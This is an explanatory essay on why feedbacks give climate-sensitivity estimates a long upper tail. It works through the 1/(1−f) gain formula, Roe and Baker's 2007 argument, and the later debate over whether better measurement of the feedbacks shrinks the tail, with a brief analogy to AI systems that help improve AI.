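# Why feedbacks can keep catastrophic uncertainty wide: climate sensitivity and AI

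## What are climate sensitivity and a feedback factor?

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm, averaged over the globe and the year, if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed doubled. Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate in 1896. Most people since 1979 have quoted a range that dates from July of that year, when the US National Academy of Sciences gathered nine scientists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), estimated a most probable warming near 3°C and a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has the same range. The uncertainty had apparently not narrowed in 34 years, despite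 faster computers and better observations. Chris Hope, an economist at Cambridge, has estimated that halving it would be worth trillions of dollars, according to Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*.

Charney's group based the original range on just five simulations from two American laboratories, and only one of the five had been published. They took a lower bound of 2°C from the less sensitive family of models and an upper bound of 3.5°C from the more realistic of the sensitive ones. To allow for error, they then reduced the lower bound by only half a degree, because they had found no evidence that the models lacked any appreciable damping process, and raised the upper bound by a full degree, because they distrusted how the models treated high clouds.

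The 1979 and 2013 ranges are also less alike than their identical limits make them seem. The IPCC raised the lower limit to 2°C in 2007 and restored the earlier limit in 2013. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, point out that Charney's group wrote of a "probable error", whereas the IPCC more definitely meant a chance of at least 66 percent that the true value lies inside the range. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that the 1979 range was far too narrow given what scientists knew then. On that view, research did reduce the uncertainty, but the range stayed the same because scientists also learned to state their uncertainty more honestly. Sherwood and Forest add an institutional reason why the range did not narrow, which is that IPCC authors review research and are not allowed to do their own, so they had limited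 means of combining estimates that disagreed.

In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) looked for the cause in the climate itself, where feedbacks magnify small errors into large ones. Their argument requires a few definitions and one line of algebra.

### Warming without feedbacks

Clouds, airborne particles, snow and ice reflect back to space about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The planet absorbs the rest and emits the energy as thermal radiation. In a steady climate, the energy absorbed equals the energy emitted. A radiative forcing is a change in that balance imposed from outside the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide is a positive forcing because it absorbs thermal radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Charney and colleagues estimated that doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about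 4 watts per square metre, plus or minus 25%. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, give a similar figure of 3.93, plus or minus about 12%.

A planet out of balance in this way warms, and it radiates more energy as it warms, until outgoing energy again matches incoming energy. How far it warms depends on how much extra energy it loses for each degree of warming. That quantity is the net feedback parameter, λ, and climate sensitivity is the forcing divided by λ. A larger λ means a more stable climate, because less warming is enough to restore the balance.

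Suppose first that only temperature changes, while atmospheric moisture, ice and clouds stay the same. The Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a hot body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, then fixes λ. Roe (2009) calculates in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* that an idealised planet radiating at 255 kelvin (−18°C) warms by 0.26°C for each watt per square metre of forcing. Climate models with all other responses switched off give slightly more, about 0.3°C, because the atmosphere absorbs part of the outgoing radiation. At that rate, four watts per square metre produce 1.2°C of warming, and λ is about 3.3 watts per square metre per degree. Hardly anyone disputes this part of the calculation.

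### Adding the feedbacks

Warming also changes other things that affect the energy balance. A feedback is any process through which the climate's response to a forcing causes further forcing. The feedback factor, f, is the fraction of the response that returns as further forcing.

Let f be one half. The carbon dioxide supplies 1.2°C of warming. The processes which that warming sets off add half as much again, 0.6°C. Those 0.6 degrees set off the same processes and add 0.3°C, then 0.15°C, and so on. The additions shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, which is 2.4°C. For any f between 0 and 1 the rounds make a geometric series:

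1.2 + 1.2f + 1.2f² + 1.2f³ + … = 1.2/(1 − f)

The same formula can be derived more directly. If T is the final warming, it is the sum of the 1.2°C due to carbon dioxide alone and the warming that the feedbacks contribute, which is f times T. So T = 1.2 + fT, and solving for T gives T = 1.2/(1 − f). Roe derives the formula this way, which is truer to the physics because all the processes operate together rather than one after another. The formula compares the old equilibrium with the new one and leaves out the long adjustment between them. It also takes f to be the same at every temperature, which is a simplification.

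The gain, 1/(1 − f), is the ratio of the response with the feedback to the response without it. A feedback factor of f cancels a fraction f of the extra energy that each degree of warming would otherwise send to space, so λ falls from 3.3 to 3.3 × (1 − f).

| Feedback factor f | Gain | Eventual warming from doubled CO₂ | λ (watts per square metre per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2°C | 3.33 |
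| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.4°C | 1.67 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 3.4°C | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 4.8°C | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 8.0°C | 0.50 |

The third column shows that each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last. Raising f from 0.65 to 0.75 adds 1.4°C to the eventual warming, and raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 adds 3.2°C. Solving the formula for f converts Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C into feedback factors between 0.20 and 0.73. Forster and colleagues estimated λ at 1.16 from studies of individual processes, which almost exactly matches the row for 0.65.

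Symbols and terms differ between papers. Forster and colleagues give the net feedback parameter a minus sign. Roe uses λ for the reciprocal quantity, the degrees of warming per watt of forcing. An influential 1984 paper by James Hansen and colleagues swapped the meanings of "gain" and "feedback factor", and much of the climate literature followed it, as Roe and Baker complain in a note.

Roe traces the algebra to Harold Black, an engineer who came up with it in 1927 while looking for a way to cancel distortion in telephone relays. The formula holds for any system that feeds a fixed proportion of its output back into its input. AI software that does part of the work of improving AI software may be such a system.

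### The main feedbacks, and how they combine

Three feedbacks dominate the calculation for the climate.

- **Water vapour with lapse rate.** Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a strong greenhouse gas, while the upper air warms faster than the surface and so radiates some of the extra heat away; researchers usually count the two together because models with more of the one have more of the other.
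- **Ice albedo.** Snow and ice melt and expose darker land and sea, which absorb sunlight that the ice had reflected.
- **Clouds.** Low clouds mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and high clouds mostly warm it by trapping heat, so the feedback depends on how warming changes each kind, which is the most uncertain part of the whole sum.

LibreTexts' *Feedback*, a textbook chapter by the atmospheric scientist Dargan Frierson, converts the IPCC's 2021 estimates into feedback factors of about 0.4 for water vapour with lapse rate, 0.1 for ice albedo and 0.13 for clouds. To find their joint effect, one adds the factors to get 0.63 and then applies the formula to the sum, which gives 3.2°C.

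Adding up the warmings instead would give an answer that is much too low. Acting alone, water vapour with lapse rate would add 0.8°C to the initial 1.2°C of warming, ice would add 0.13°C and clouds 0.18°C. These additions come to 1.1°C, but the three feedbacks together add 2.0°C, because each one acts on all the warming, including the part that the others have produced. For example, when water vapour and ice have already brought f to 0.5, the cloud feedback raises the eventual warming from 2.4 to 3.2°C, more than four times the increase it would cause alone. The other feedbacks amplify an error in the cloud feedback in the same way.

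Roe gives a cleaner example of how feedbacks combine. One feedback has a gain of 1.5 on its own and another has a gain of 2.0, so their feedback factors are 1/3 and 1/2. Together they produce a gain of 6, because the factors add up to 5/6 and the gain is 1/(1 − f). Adding each feedback's extra response to the original response would give only 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5.

Negative feedbacks, those with f below zero, damp the response and bring the gain below 1. A feedback that amplifies by 80 percent does not come close to cancelling one that damps by 80 percent. Their feedback factors are 0.44 and −4, so together they leave the system with about a fifth of its original response. A negative feedback, however strong, can only push the warming towards zero, while there is no corresponding limit on how much a positive feedback can amplify it.

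### When f reaches 1

At f = 1, each round of warming is as large as the last, so the series 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + … has no finite sum and the formula divides by zero. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. At f = 1.2 the formula gives −6°C, which would mean that extra heat causes cooling. This result is meaningless because the formula assumes that the system settles into a new equilibrium, and that assumption has failed.

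When f is 1, λ is zero, so a warmer planet loses no more energy than a cooler one and cannot shed the surplus. When f exceeds 1, warming makes the surplus larger. Roe describes the result as runaway growth, and adds that in a real system some other process eventually stops it. The simple formula leaves out that process, so it does not apply. Feedbacks not far above their estimated values would be enough to bring f to 1. Two feedbacks of 0.4 give a warming of 6°C, and adding a third of only 0.2 leaves no equilibrium, as the LibreTexts chapter notes. Any f between 0 and 1 produces a larger warming that still comes to an end, so positive feedback by itself does not imply a runaway, although people often suppose that it does.

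### Distributions and their tails

Scientists don't know f exactly, so they describe climate sensitivity with a probability distribution instead of a single number. The distribution is a curve over the possible values, and the area under the curve between any two values is the probability that the true value lies between them. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is symmetric, so an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction. A distribution is skewed when one side stretches out further than the other.

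Estimates of climate sensitivity were already skewed in 1979, when Charney and colleagues used simple models to estimate λ at 1.7, plus or minus 0.8. They divided the forcing by these values and got a likely warming of 2.4°C, with a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C. Although the error in λ is symmetric, the warming range extends 0.8°C below the likely value and 2.1°C above it.

The upper tail is the probability that lies far above the central estimate. The IPCC's 2013 range had an upper tail, because sensitivity was "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C, which in the panel's vocabulary allows up to one chance in ten. A tail is long if it extends far above the central estimate, as in the distributions that Roe and Baker surveyed, which give small but finite probabilities to very large warming. "Fat" is a stricter term that describes how slowly the probability falls. If the chance of exceeding a given warming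 halves with every further degree, it falls by a factor of 32 between 5 and 10°C and by a factor of about a thousand between 10 and 20°C. That tail is long but not fat. In a fat tail, the chance falls only as a power of the value. If the power is two, each doubling of the warming divides the chance by four, whether the starting point is 10°C or 100°C, so extreme values do not become negligible as quickly. A skewed distribution may or may not have a fat tail.

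Much of the expected damage from warming (the damage at each level of warming, weighted by its probability) may lie in the upper tail, because harm can rise with temperature faster than probability falls. Anyone who decides to wait for better knowledge also assumes that it will come in time. Verner Suomi, who wrote the foreword to the 1979 report, doubted this because he expected the ocean to delay the visible warming.

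## Why does a feedback turn a symmetric error into a long upper tail?

In 2007, Roe and Baker claimed that positive feedbacks amplify errors, that this gives the uncertainty about warming a long upper tail, and that better measurement of the feedbacks will therefore do little to narrow the range. The first two claims follow almost entirely from the formula 1.2/(1 − f). The third is also a forecast about research, so it needs more support.

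### How an error in f grows

Suppose that f is higher than scientists believe by a small amount, d. The overlooked feedback acts on the whole of the warming, which the known feedbacks have already multiplied by the gain, G. It therefore adds d × G × 1.2°C. All the feedbacks then amplify that addition, which multiplies it by G again. Two factors of G appear, so

error in G ≈ G² × error in f

Calculus gives the same answer, because the slope of 1/(1 − f) is 1/(1 − f)². At a gain of 3, or a warming of 3.6°C, the feedbacks magnify an error in f nine times. An error of 0.01 in f changes the eventual warming by about 0.01°C with no other feedbacks, 0.11°C at a gain of 3, and 0.5°C when f is 0.85.

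The rule depends only on the total f, so an error in a weak feedback changes the result as much as an equal error in a strong one. The rule applies to real changes in the feedbacks as well as to errors in estimating them. Roe and Baker suggest that the climate may have been acutely sensitive during some extreme periods, such as the great warmth of the Eocene, about 50 million years ago. Modest changes in several feedbacks could have caused this if they all acted in the same direction.

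These ideas predate Roe and Baker's 2007 paper. In *Climate Sensitivity*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1984) concluded that when feedback is already strong, a moderate addition can greatly raise climate sensitivity, and they named clouds as the largest source of uncertainty. The day Roe and Baker's paper appeared, climate scientists at the blog RealClimate pointed out that Hansen's group and Michael Schlesinger, in a 1988 chapter, had shown essentially the same result. Roe traces the squared rule back further, to the Charney report, and says a 2006 chapter by Myles Allen and colleagues had already described the small chance of an extremely large response. Roe and Baker added a compact formula for the whole distribution and the conclusion they drew from it about measurement.

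### From a bell curve to a lopsided one

The squared rule treats errors in both directions alike, but it holds only for small errors, and the actual uncertainty in f is too large for it. For their main illustration, Roe and Baker gave f a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 0.52 and 0.78. Over a range this wide, equal steps above and below the mean have very unequal effects.

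| Feedback factor f | Position in the bell curve | Eventual warming | Difference from the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | two standard deviations below the mean | 2.0°C | −1.5°C |
| 0.52 | one below | 2.5°C | −0.9°C |
| 0.65 | mean | 3.4°C | 0 |
| 0.78 | one above | 5.5°C | +2.0°C |
| 0.91 | two above | 13.3°C | +9.9°C |

The squared rule predicts a change of 1.3°C for one step in either direction. A third step upward raises f to 1.04, where no equilibrium exists. The bell curve puts about 0.4 percent of its probability on values of f of 1 or more, which Roe and Baker call unphysical.

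The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *This Climate Goes to Eleven* (2007), made the same point by simulation. He drew 10,000 values of f from a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest quarter of the draws spanned 0.28 and the highest quarter 0.29, so the values were nearly symmetric. When he converted each draw into a gain, the lowest quarter ran from 1.3 to 2.1 and the highest quarter from 3.0 to almost 26. He assumed nothing about the climate except a positive linear feedback, and he notes that the result applies to any system with one.

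The median warming, the value with half the probability on each side, stays at 3.4°C however wide the bell curve for f is. Half of the curve lies above f = 0.65, and a higher f always means more warming, so half of the probability must lie above 3.4°C, the warming that 0.65 produces. Widening the curve does move the 95th percentile a long way up and the 5th percentile a short way down.

To get the full distribution, Roe and Baker changed the variable from f to warming, T. The probability that f lies in some narrow interval equals the probability that T lies in the matching interval, because they are the same event. What changes is the width of the interval. Since f = 1 − 1.2/T, a small change in T corresponds to a change in f that is 1.2/T² times as large. The probability density of T (the height of its curve, in probability per degree) is therefore 1.2/T² times the density of f at the matching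 point. With m for the mean of f and σ for its standard deviation, the result is

density of T = [1/(σ√(2π))] × [1.2/T²] × exp{−½ [(1 − m − 1.2/T)/σ]²}

The first factor is the usual constant that gives a bell curve an area of 1. The second accounts for the difference in width between an interval of T and the matching interval of f. Warming between 3 and 4°C corresponds to values of f from 0.60 to 0.70, an interval of 0.10, whereas warming between 10 and 11°C corresponds to an interval of only 0.011. At high temperatures, a small amount of probability is therefore spread over many degrees, which makes the curve low and long there. The third factor is the bell curve itself, evaluated at the f that produces T. As T rises, this factor levels off instead of dropping quickly towards zero like an ordinary bell curve, because f stays below 1 however large T becomes. In the illustrative case, it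 levels off at about 3 percent of its peak.

If the feedback factor has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the most likely value of climate sensitivity is 2.8°C, well below the median. There is about a 3 percent chance that sensitivity is below 2°C and about a 26 percent chance that it is above 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's range. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) puts the 5th and 95th percentiles at 2.1 and 8.6°C.

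This tail is fat by the strict definition. At very high temperatures the third factor hardly changes, so the density falls as 1/T² and the chance of exceeding a given warming only halves each time the warming doubles. But the curve doesn't approach that pattern until near 100°C, where the formula can't be trusted. The tail is fat because of the small part of the bell curve next to f = 1, and the skew between 2 and 8°C doesn't depend on that part. When Roe and Baker cut off every value of f that would give more than 8°C, the rest of the distribution changed little.

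### Could the shape be an artefact?

The formula rests on two assumptions that could reasonably be questioned. One is that f follows a bell curve. Roe defends this with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent errors tends towards a normal distribution even if the individual errors don't follow one. But there are only three main feedbacks, and one of them supplies most of the uncertainty, so the theorem gives limited support. Even so, the result is still skewed under most other distributions of f. Roe and Armour measured the skew by dividing the distance from the median up to the 95th percentile by the distance from the median down to the 5th. This ratio is 1 for a symmetric distribution and 4 in the illustrative case. To bring it to 1 by changing the shape of f's distribution, they had to skew that distribution strongly in the opposite direction, and they knew of no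 reason to expect this. If the mean of f were zero, the ratio would be only 1.2, so the strong skew arises in systems whose feedbacks are strongly positive on balance.

The other assumption is that f stays the same as the planet warms. If the feedbacks weakened with warming, the largest responses would be smaller. A hotter planet sheds heat more efficiently, and extra water vapour matters less when the air already holds a lot of it. Roe and Baker estimated that these two effects lower f by about 0.003 for each degree of warming, and that removing the skew would take a fall of about 0.15 per degree. Roe and Armour later surveyed published climate model studies and found that the fall could be as large as about 0.04 per degree, which would reduce the ratio from 4 to 2.8. They calculated that a fall of about 0.07 per degree would eliminate the tail above roughly 8°C. The skew is therefore hard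 to remove, but the extreme end of the tail depends on how feedbacks behave in a much hotter climate, which few studies had tested.

The shape of the tail also depends on the prior, the probability distribution that a researcher assumes before looking at the evidence. Roe and Baker show that their formula follows from treating all values of f as equally likely beforehand and then updating on a measurement of f with a normal error. Some researchers instead started by treating all values of climate sensitivity as equally likely, which removes the factor 1.2/T² and makes the tail even fatter for the same data.

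### The inputs, and how well the formula fits

Roe and Baker took their means and standard deviations from two comparisons of climate models, published by Robert Colman in 2003 and by Brian Soden and Isaac Held in 2006. Each entry below gives the mean feedback factor across the models, followed by the standard deviation.

| Feedback | Colman | Soden and Held |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour with lapse rate | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
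| Clouds | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |
| Ice albedo | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Total | 0.70 ± 0.14 | 0.62 ± 0.13 |

The means add directly, but independent errors partly cancel, so one combines the standard deviations by adding their squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives the largest error a dominant weight. Clouds supply only a quarter of the total feedback in Colman's models and about a third in Soden and Held's, yet they account for 63 and 88 percent of the squared uncertainty. Clouds are therefore the main reason the distribution of f is wide. They do not explain why the distribution of warming is lopsided, because the same spread in f from any other source would produce the same tail. RealClimate credits Roe and Baker with clearing up confusion on this point.

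These standard deviations measure the spread among the models, which may be smaller than their actual errors, since several models can contain the same mistake. Roe and Baker also allow σ to include real variation in the strength of the feedbacks, and the uncertainty from that variation would remain even if scientists understood every process perfectly.

They first tested the formula against results from climateprediction.net, a project that had run about 5,700 versions of a climate model with different settings, including different treatments of clouds. The formula reproduced the project's distribution quite well with the totals in the table as inputs, and more closely with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which were chosen to fit. They then fitted the formula to distributions from six other studies, which had used various methods, and again found good agreement except in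 parts of the tails.

The comparison that used the totals from the table is the stronger test, because Roe and Baker had not adjusted those numbers to match the answer. The six fits are weaker evidence, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can follow many single-peaked, lopsided curves. Roe and Baker also say in a note that one of the six studies had used an equation of the same form as theirs, so agreement there was guaranteed. The fits support the claim that published distributions share a shape, but they do not show that the studies agreed about the strength of the feedbacks, since the fitted means ranged from 0.15 to 0.86.

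### The same skew in observed warming

One can also estimate climate sensitivity without modelling any feedback, by comparing the warming so far with the forcing that caused it. Roe and Armour used a warming of 0.76°C since pre-industrial times, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Human activity had imposed a forcing of about 1.64 watts per square metre, of which 0.74 was still going into the ocean. The warming had already balanced the remaining 0.90 by sending more energy to space. Dividing 0.90 by 0.76 gives a λ of about 1.2 watts per square metre per degree. In their calculation, doubling carbon dioxide imposes 3.7 watts per square metre, so the implied sensitivity is 3.7/1.2, or about 3.1°C.

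Thermometers measure the warming fairly well, but the net forcing of 0.90 has a standard deviation of 0.55, mainly because airborne particles from pollution reflect an uncertain amount of sunlight, which offsets part of the greenhouse forcing. The calculation divides by the net forcing. If the true value is one standard deviation higher, 1.45, the sensitivity falls to 1.9°C. If it is one standard deviation lower, 0.35, the sensitivity rises to 8.0°C. A symmetric error in the forcing therefore becomes an extremely lopsided error in the sensitivity, since the data leave open the possibility that a very small net forcing produced all of the observed warming. Roe and Armour put the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 1.5, 3.0 and 12.1°C. The ratio that measures skew is 6, compared with 4 for the estimate from feedbacks.

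The two results resemble each other because λ is proportional to 1 − f, so both methods divide by a quantity that is small and uncertain. Their agreement is therefore not fully independent confirmation. Roe and Armour show that, with the warming and the ocean's heat uptake well measured, a broad and nearly symmetric uncertainty in the forcing implies a broad and nearly symmetric uncertainty in f. The observations imply a mean f of a little over 0.6 and a standard deviation of a little over 0.2, which is wider than the spread among the climate models. This was part of their answer to critics who had called the 2007 analysis a mathematical artefact.

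### The claim about better measurement

Roe and Baker's most consequential claim was that foreseeable progress on the physical processes "will not yield large reductions in the envelope of climate sensitivity". They based this on how the distribution changes as σ shrinks. With the mean of f held at 0.65, their formula puts 14 percent of the probability between 4.5 and 8°C if σ is 0.30, and 18 percent if σ is either 0.20 or 0.10. As σ shrinks, some probability moves into this interval from the far tail, replacing what moves out of it towards the median. The peak of the distribution also rises, from 2.4 to 3.0°C as σ falls from 0.20 to 0.10. A large improvement in knowledge would therefore leave the chance of warming moderately above the IPCC's range about the same.

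The chance of warming above 8°C does fall steadily, as Roe and Baker acknowledge, from 25 to 16 to 2 percent over the same three values of σ. When Shalizi halved the standard deviation of f to 0.05 in his simulation, the boundary of the top quarter of gains moved only from 3.0 to 2.7, but the largest gain dropped from almost 26 to 5. He took this as evidence that the distribution narrows slowly, though someone worried mainly about the extremes could take it as evidence that it narrows quickly.

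Roe and Baker thought that the insensitivity to σ was a likely reason why three decades of research had not narrowed the range. Their argument does not rule out the simpler explanation that σ itself had hardly shrunk. Roe later compared the results of the two model comparisons with estimates that Hansen's group had made with a single model in the mid-1980s, and found their similarity remarkable after more than twenty years of intensive research.

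They also suggested there may be a practical limit to how well anyone can predict climate sensitivity. The bloggers at RealClimate warned readers against concluding that it was "effectively unknowable", because the evidence for the middle of the range was strong and low values were much easier to rule out than high ones. The bloggers expected evidence from past climates to make the tail thinner than Roe and Baker's calculation implied.

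Roe and Baker did not expect the range in the next IPCC report to differ greatly from the 2 to 4.5°C of 2007. They were right about the 2013 report, which gave 1.5 to 4.5°C, but the panel narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. By then, critics had also disputed Roe and Baker's reasoning, including their choice to judge progress by the probability that climate sensitivity lies between 4.5 and 8°C instead of by the width of the whole distribution.

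## Does measuring the feedbacks better shrink the tail?

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) made the first detailed objection to Roe and Baker's claim about measurement two years after it was published, in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*. They kept Roe and Baker's formula and bell curve for f but came to the opposite conclusion. They agreed that feedbacks magnify errors, but reasoned that if a small uncertainty in f becomes a large uncertainty in the warming, then reducing the uncertainty in f should greatly reduce the uncertainty in the warming.

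### The width of the distribution

The squared rule implies that better measurement helps. Near the middle of the distribution, the spread of the warming is about 1.2/(1 − m)² times the spread of f, where m is the mean of f. For a mean of 0.65, the multiplier is 9.8. The multiplier doesn't depend on the spread of f, so halving that spread roughly halves the spread of the warming. Hannart and colleagues also derived an exact relation for the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. It shows that when f has a symmetric distribution, this range shrinks slightly faster for the warming than for f.

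The table below keeps the mean of f at 0.65 and changes only the standard deviation, σ.

| σ | Middle half of the distribution | Chance of 4.5 to 8°C | Chance of more than 8°C | Part of the last column with f of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 to 5.6°C | 18% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.13 | 2.7 to 4.6°C | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 2.9 to 4.2°C | 18% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 3.1 to 3.8°C | 5% | 0.003% | practically none |

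A reader can check an entry by converting the temperature limits into feedback factors. A warming of 4.5°C requires an f of 0.733, and 8°C requires 0.85. When σ is 0.10, an f of 0.85 lies two standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve has 2.3 percent of its area beyond that point.

The formula gives no equilibrium when f is 1 or higher. The table counts these values as warming of more than 8°C, whereas Hannart and colleagues discard them and rescale the rest of the curve so that its area is 1. Their method lowers the chance of exceeding 8°C from 16 to 12 percent in the first row and makes almost no difference in the others.

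The middle half of the distribution is 3.1°C wide in the first row, 1.4°C in the third and 0.7°C in the last, so each halving of σ at least halves the width. The chance of exceeding 8°C falls by a factor of about 5,000 from the first row to the last. Only the column for 4.5 to 8°C stays nearly constant over the first three rows, and Roe and Baker based their conclusion on that column.

Hannart and colleagues call this constancy a mathematical artefact. The probability in any fixed interval a little above the centre of a distribution behaves the same way. A very narrow distribution does not reach the interval, and a very wide one has most of its probability elsewhere, so the probability inside the interval must peak at some intermediate width and hardly change near that peak. This happens even without a feedback. A bell curve centred on zero puts 16 percent of its probability between 1 and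 3 if its standard deviation is 1, 24 percent if it is 2, and 17 percent if it is 4. For the interval from 4.5 to 8°C, the peak comes at a σ of about 0.14. By coincidence, that is almost exactly the spread Roe and Baker had taken from the climate models, so they were judging progress by this probability where it was least sensitive to changes in σ.

Below a σ of about 0.10, the chance of 4.5 to 8°C falls steeply as well. Hannart and colleagues thought σ might already be that low, because they put the spread among climate models at about 0.09. They drew partly on the same comparison by Soden and Held from which Roe and Baker had derived 0.13. Roe and Armour later objected that the models of that generation covered too little of the observed uncertainty in the forcing, and therefore probably too little of the uncertainty in f. Roe and Armour's own figures for the observed warming and forcing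 imply a σ just over 0.2, mainly because the forcing is so uncertain. It was therefore unclear which row of the table described the state of knowledge in 2009.

### The tail's exponent and its weight

At very high temperatures, where the tail falls off as the inverse square of the warming, its density is approximately

1.2 × h/T²

where h is the height of the curve for f at exactly f = 1. Any h above zero, however small, produces this decline. Better measurement cannot change the exponent, because a narrower bell curve still has some height at 1.

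The distribution therefore has no finite mean. The mean is the sum of each possible warming, T, multiplied by its density. Here that product is proportional to 1/T, and the area under its curve grows without limit because every doubling of T adds the same area. The standard deviation is also infinite, which is why Hannart and colleagues measured the spread by the interquartile range.

Measuring the feedbacks more precisely reduces σ, which greatly reduces h and therefore the weight of the tail. When σ is 0.13, f = 1 is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and h is about 0.08. When σ is 0.10, f = 1 is 3.5 standard deviations above and h is about 0.009, so cutting σ by less than a quarter removes nearly nine tenths of the tail. When σ is 0.05, f = 1 is 7 standard deviations above and h is about two ten-billionths.

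The infinite mean therefore matters little in practice. With a σ of 0.13, each doubling of the largest warming included, beyond 100°C, adds about 0.07°C to the mean, so raising the mean by 1°C would require including warmings of up to about three million degrees. Hannart and colleagues regarded the bell curve's infinite mean as merely inconvenient, and suggested other distributions for f that keep it below 1 and give the warming a finite mean and standard deviation. For example, if 1 − f follows a log-normal distribution (meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve), their formula gives the warming a standard deviation of 2.6°C when that of f is 0.20, and 1.1°C when it is 0.10.

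Kelly and Tan (2015), in *Learning and climate feedbacks*, used an economic model to study how the best emissions policy changes as evidence about climate sensitivity accumulates. They found that learning narrows the distribution slowly overall but quickly reduces the mass in its fat tail.

### Roe and Armour's reply

In 2011, Roe and Armour answered with a calculation about the distribution's skew rather than its width. Their ratio for skew is 4.0 in the standard case and 1.0 for a symmetric distribution. Better measurement alone would have to cut σ from 0.13 to 0.07 to bring the ratio down to 2.0, and more than ten-thousandfold to bring it to 1.0. They concluded that some skew was practically unavoidable.

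The second of these figures is less impressive than it looks. If one ignores the small part of the bell curve above f = 1, the ratio is

(0.35 + 1.64σ)/(0.35 − 1.64σ)

which equals 1 only when σ is zero. A σ of 0.01 already gives a ratio of 1.1, and the rest of the ten-thousandfold reduction only removes the last tenth. A distribution can also stay lopsided while it becomes narrow. When σ falls from 0.13 to 0.07, the 5th and 95th percentiles move from 2.1 and 8.6°C to 2.6 and 5.1°C. The ratio is still 2.0, but the range has shrunk from 6.5 to 2.5°C.

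Roe and Armour accept that the range shrinks however one measures it, but they argue that the chance of exceeding 4.5°C "remains stubbornly persistent", partly because a smaller σ also raises the most likely value. Adding the table's two probability columns gives that chance as 34, 26, 20 and 5 percent. It falls slowly at first, but at a σ of 0.07 it is 12 percent, less than half its value in the standard case.

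They also answered the charge that their result was an artefact by noting that estimates from observed warming are similarly skewed. But Hannart and colleagues had not disputed the skew when they made that charge; they were disputing the claim that better measurement doesn't help.

### What happens if the mean moves

Both sides kept the mean of f at 0.65 while reducing σ. A real measurement would change the mean too, and nobody can know beforehand in which direction.

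Suppose scientists start with a σ of 0.13 and new research will reduce it to 0.05. If their present uncertainty is well judged, the new mean will follow a bell curve around 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.12 (because 0.12² + 0.05² = 0.13²). In about three cases out of four, the new mean is low enough to put the chance of exceeding 8°C below 1 percent. In about one case out of twenty, the new mean is above 0.85, and warming above 8°C becomes more likely than not. Averaged over all possible results, the chance of exceeding 8°C is 6 percent, the same as before the research.

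Better measurement will therefore probably shrink the tail a great deal, but there is a small risk it will show that the true value lies in the tail. If the mean estimate of the feedbacks rises, the range of warming can widen even though σ has fallen, because the multiplier grows.

### Feedbacks that change as the planet warms

All these calculations assume that f stays the same however much the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, blamed the tail on that assumption. The formula approximates the Earth's energy balance by a straight line. When f is near 1 the line is almost flat, so the curvature that the approximation leaves out determines the result. Zaliapin and Ghil restored the first neglected term, which gives

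forcing = 3.33 × (1 − f) × T + a × T²

where f is now the feedback factor at the starting temperature. A positive a means that the planet sheds heat more and more readily as it warms. At f = 1 the first term disappears, and the warming is the square root of forcing/a instead of infinity. With a forcing of 4 watts per square metre and an a of 0.06, that is 8.2°C. At an f of 0.85, the warming is 5.0°C, compared with 8.0°C from the original formula.

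They also found a mistake in Roe and Baker's 2007 supplement, which briefly tested changing feedbacks. Roe and Baker had replaced T² with T multiplied by a constant, which made the equation linear again and created a new point of infinite warming. Roe and Armour later solved the full quadratic equation, so this mistake doesn't affect their figures.

According to Zaliapin and Ghil, the climate is extremely sensitive to small disturbances only near a tipping point, a threshold at which it moves to a different stable state. They illustrated this with a simple model in which ice reflects sunlight and the climate has two stable states, one like today's and one in which the Earth is frozen. The model's climate shifts from the warmer state to the frozen one if sunlight weakens by about a tenth.

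Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accepted the algebra but disputed the size of *a*. Estimates from eight published modelling studies lay between about −0.06 and 0.06, whereas Zaliapin and Ghil had drawn their curves for values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Roe and Baker added that any curve must still give about 3.5°C of warming at the feedback factor of 0.65 inferred from models, because the models already include any nonlinearity. Zaliapin and Ghil's curves lowered the central estimate along with the tail. Roe and Baker said that *a* would have to be almost ten times larger to reduce the skew significantly. That overstates their case, because the weakening that Roe and Armour found would eliminate the tail above about 8°C corresponds to an *a* of only 0.11, less than twice the largest published value. The same weakening also halves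 the ratio for skew to 2.0.

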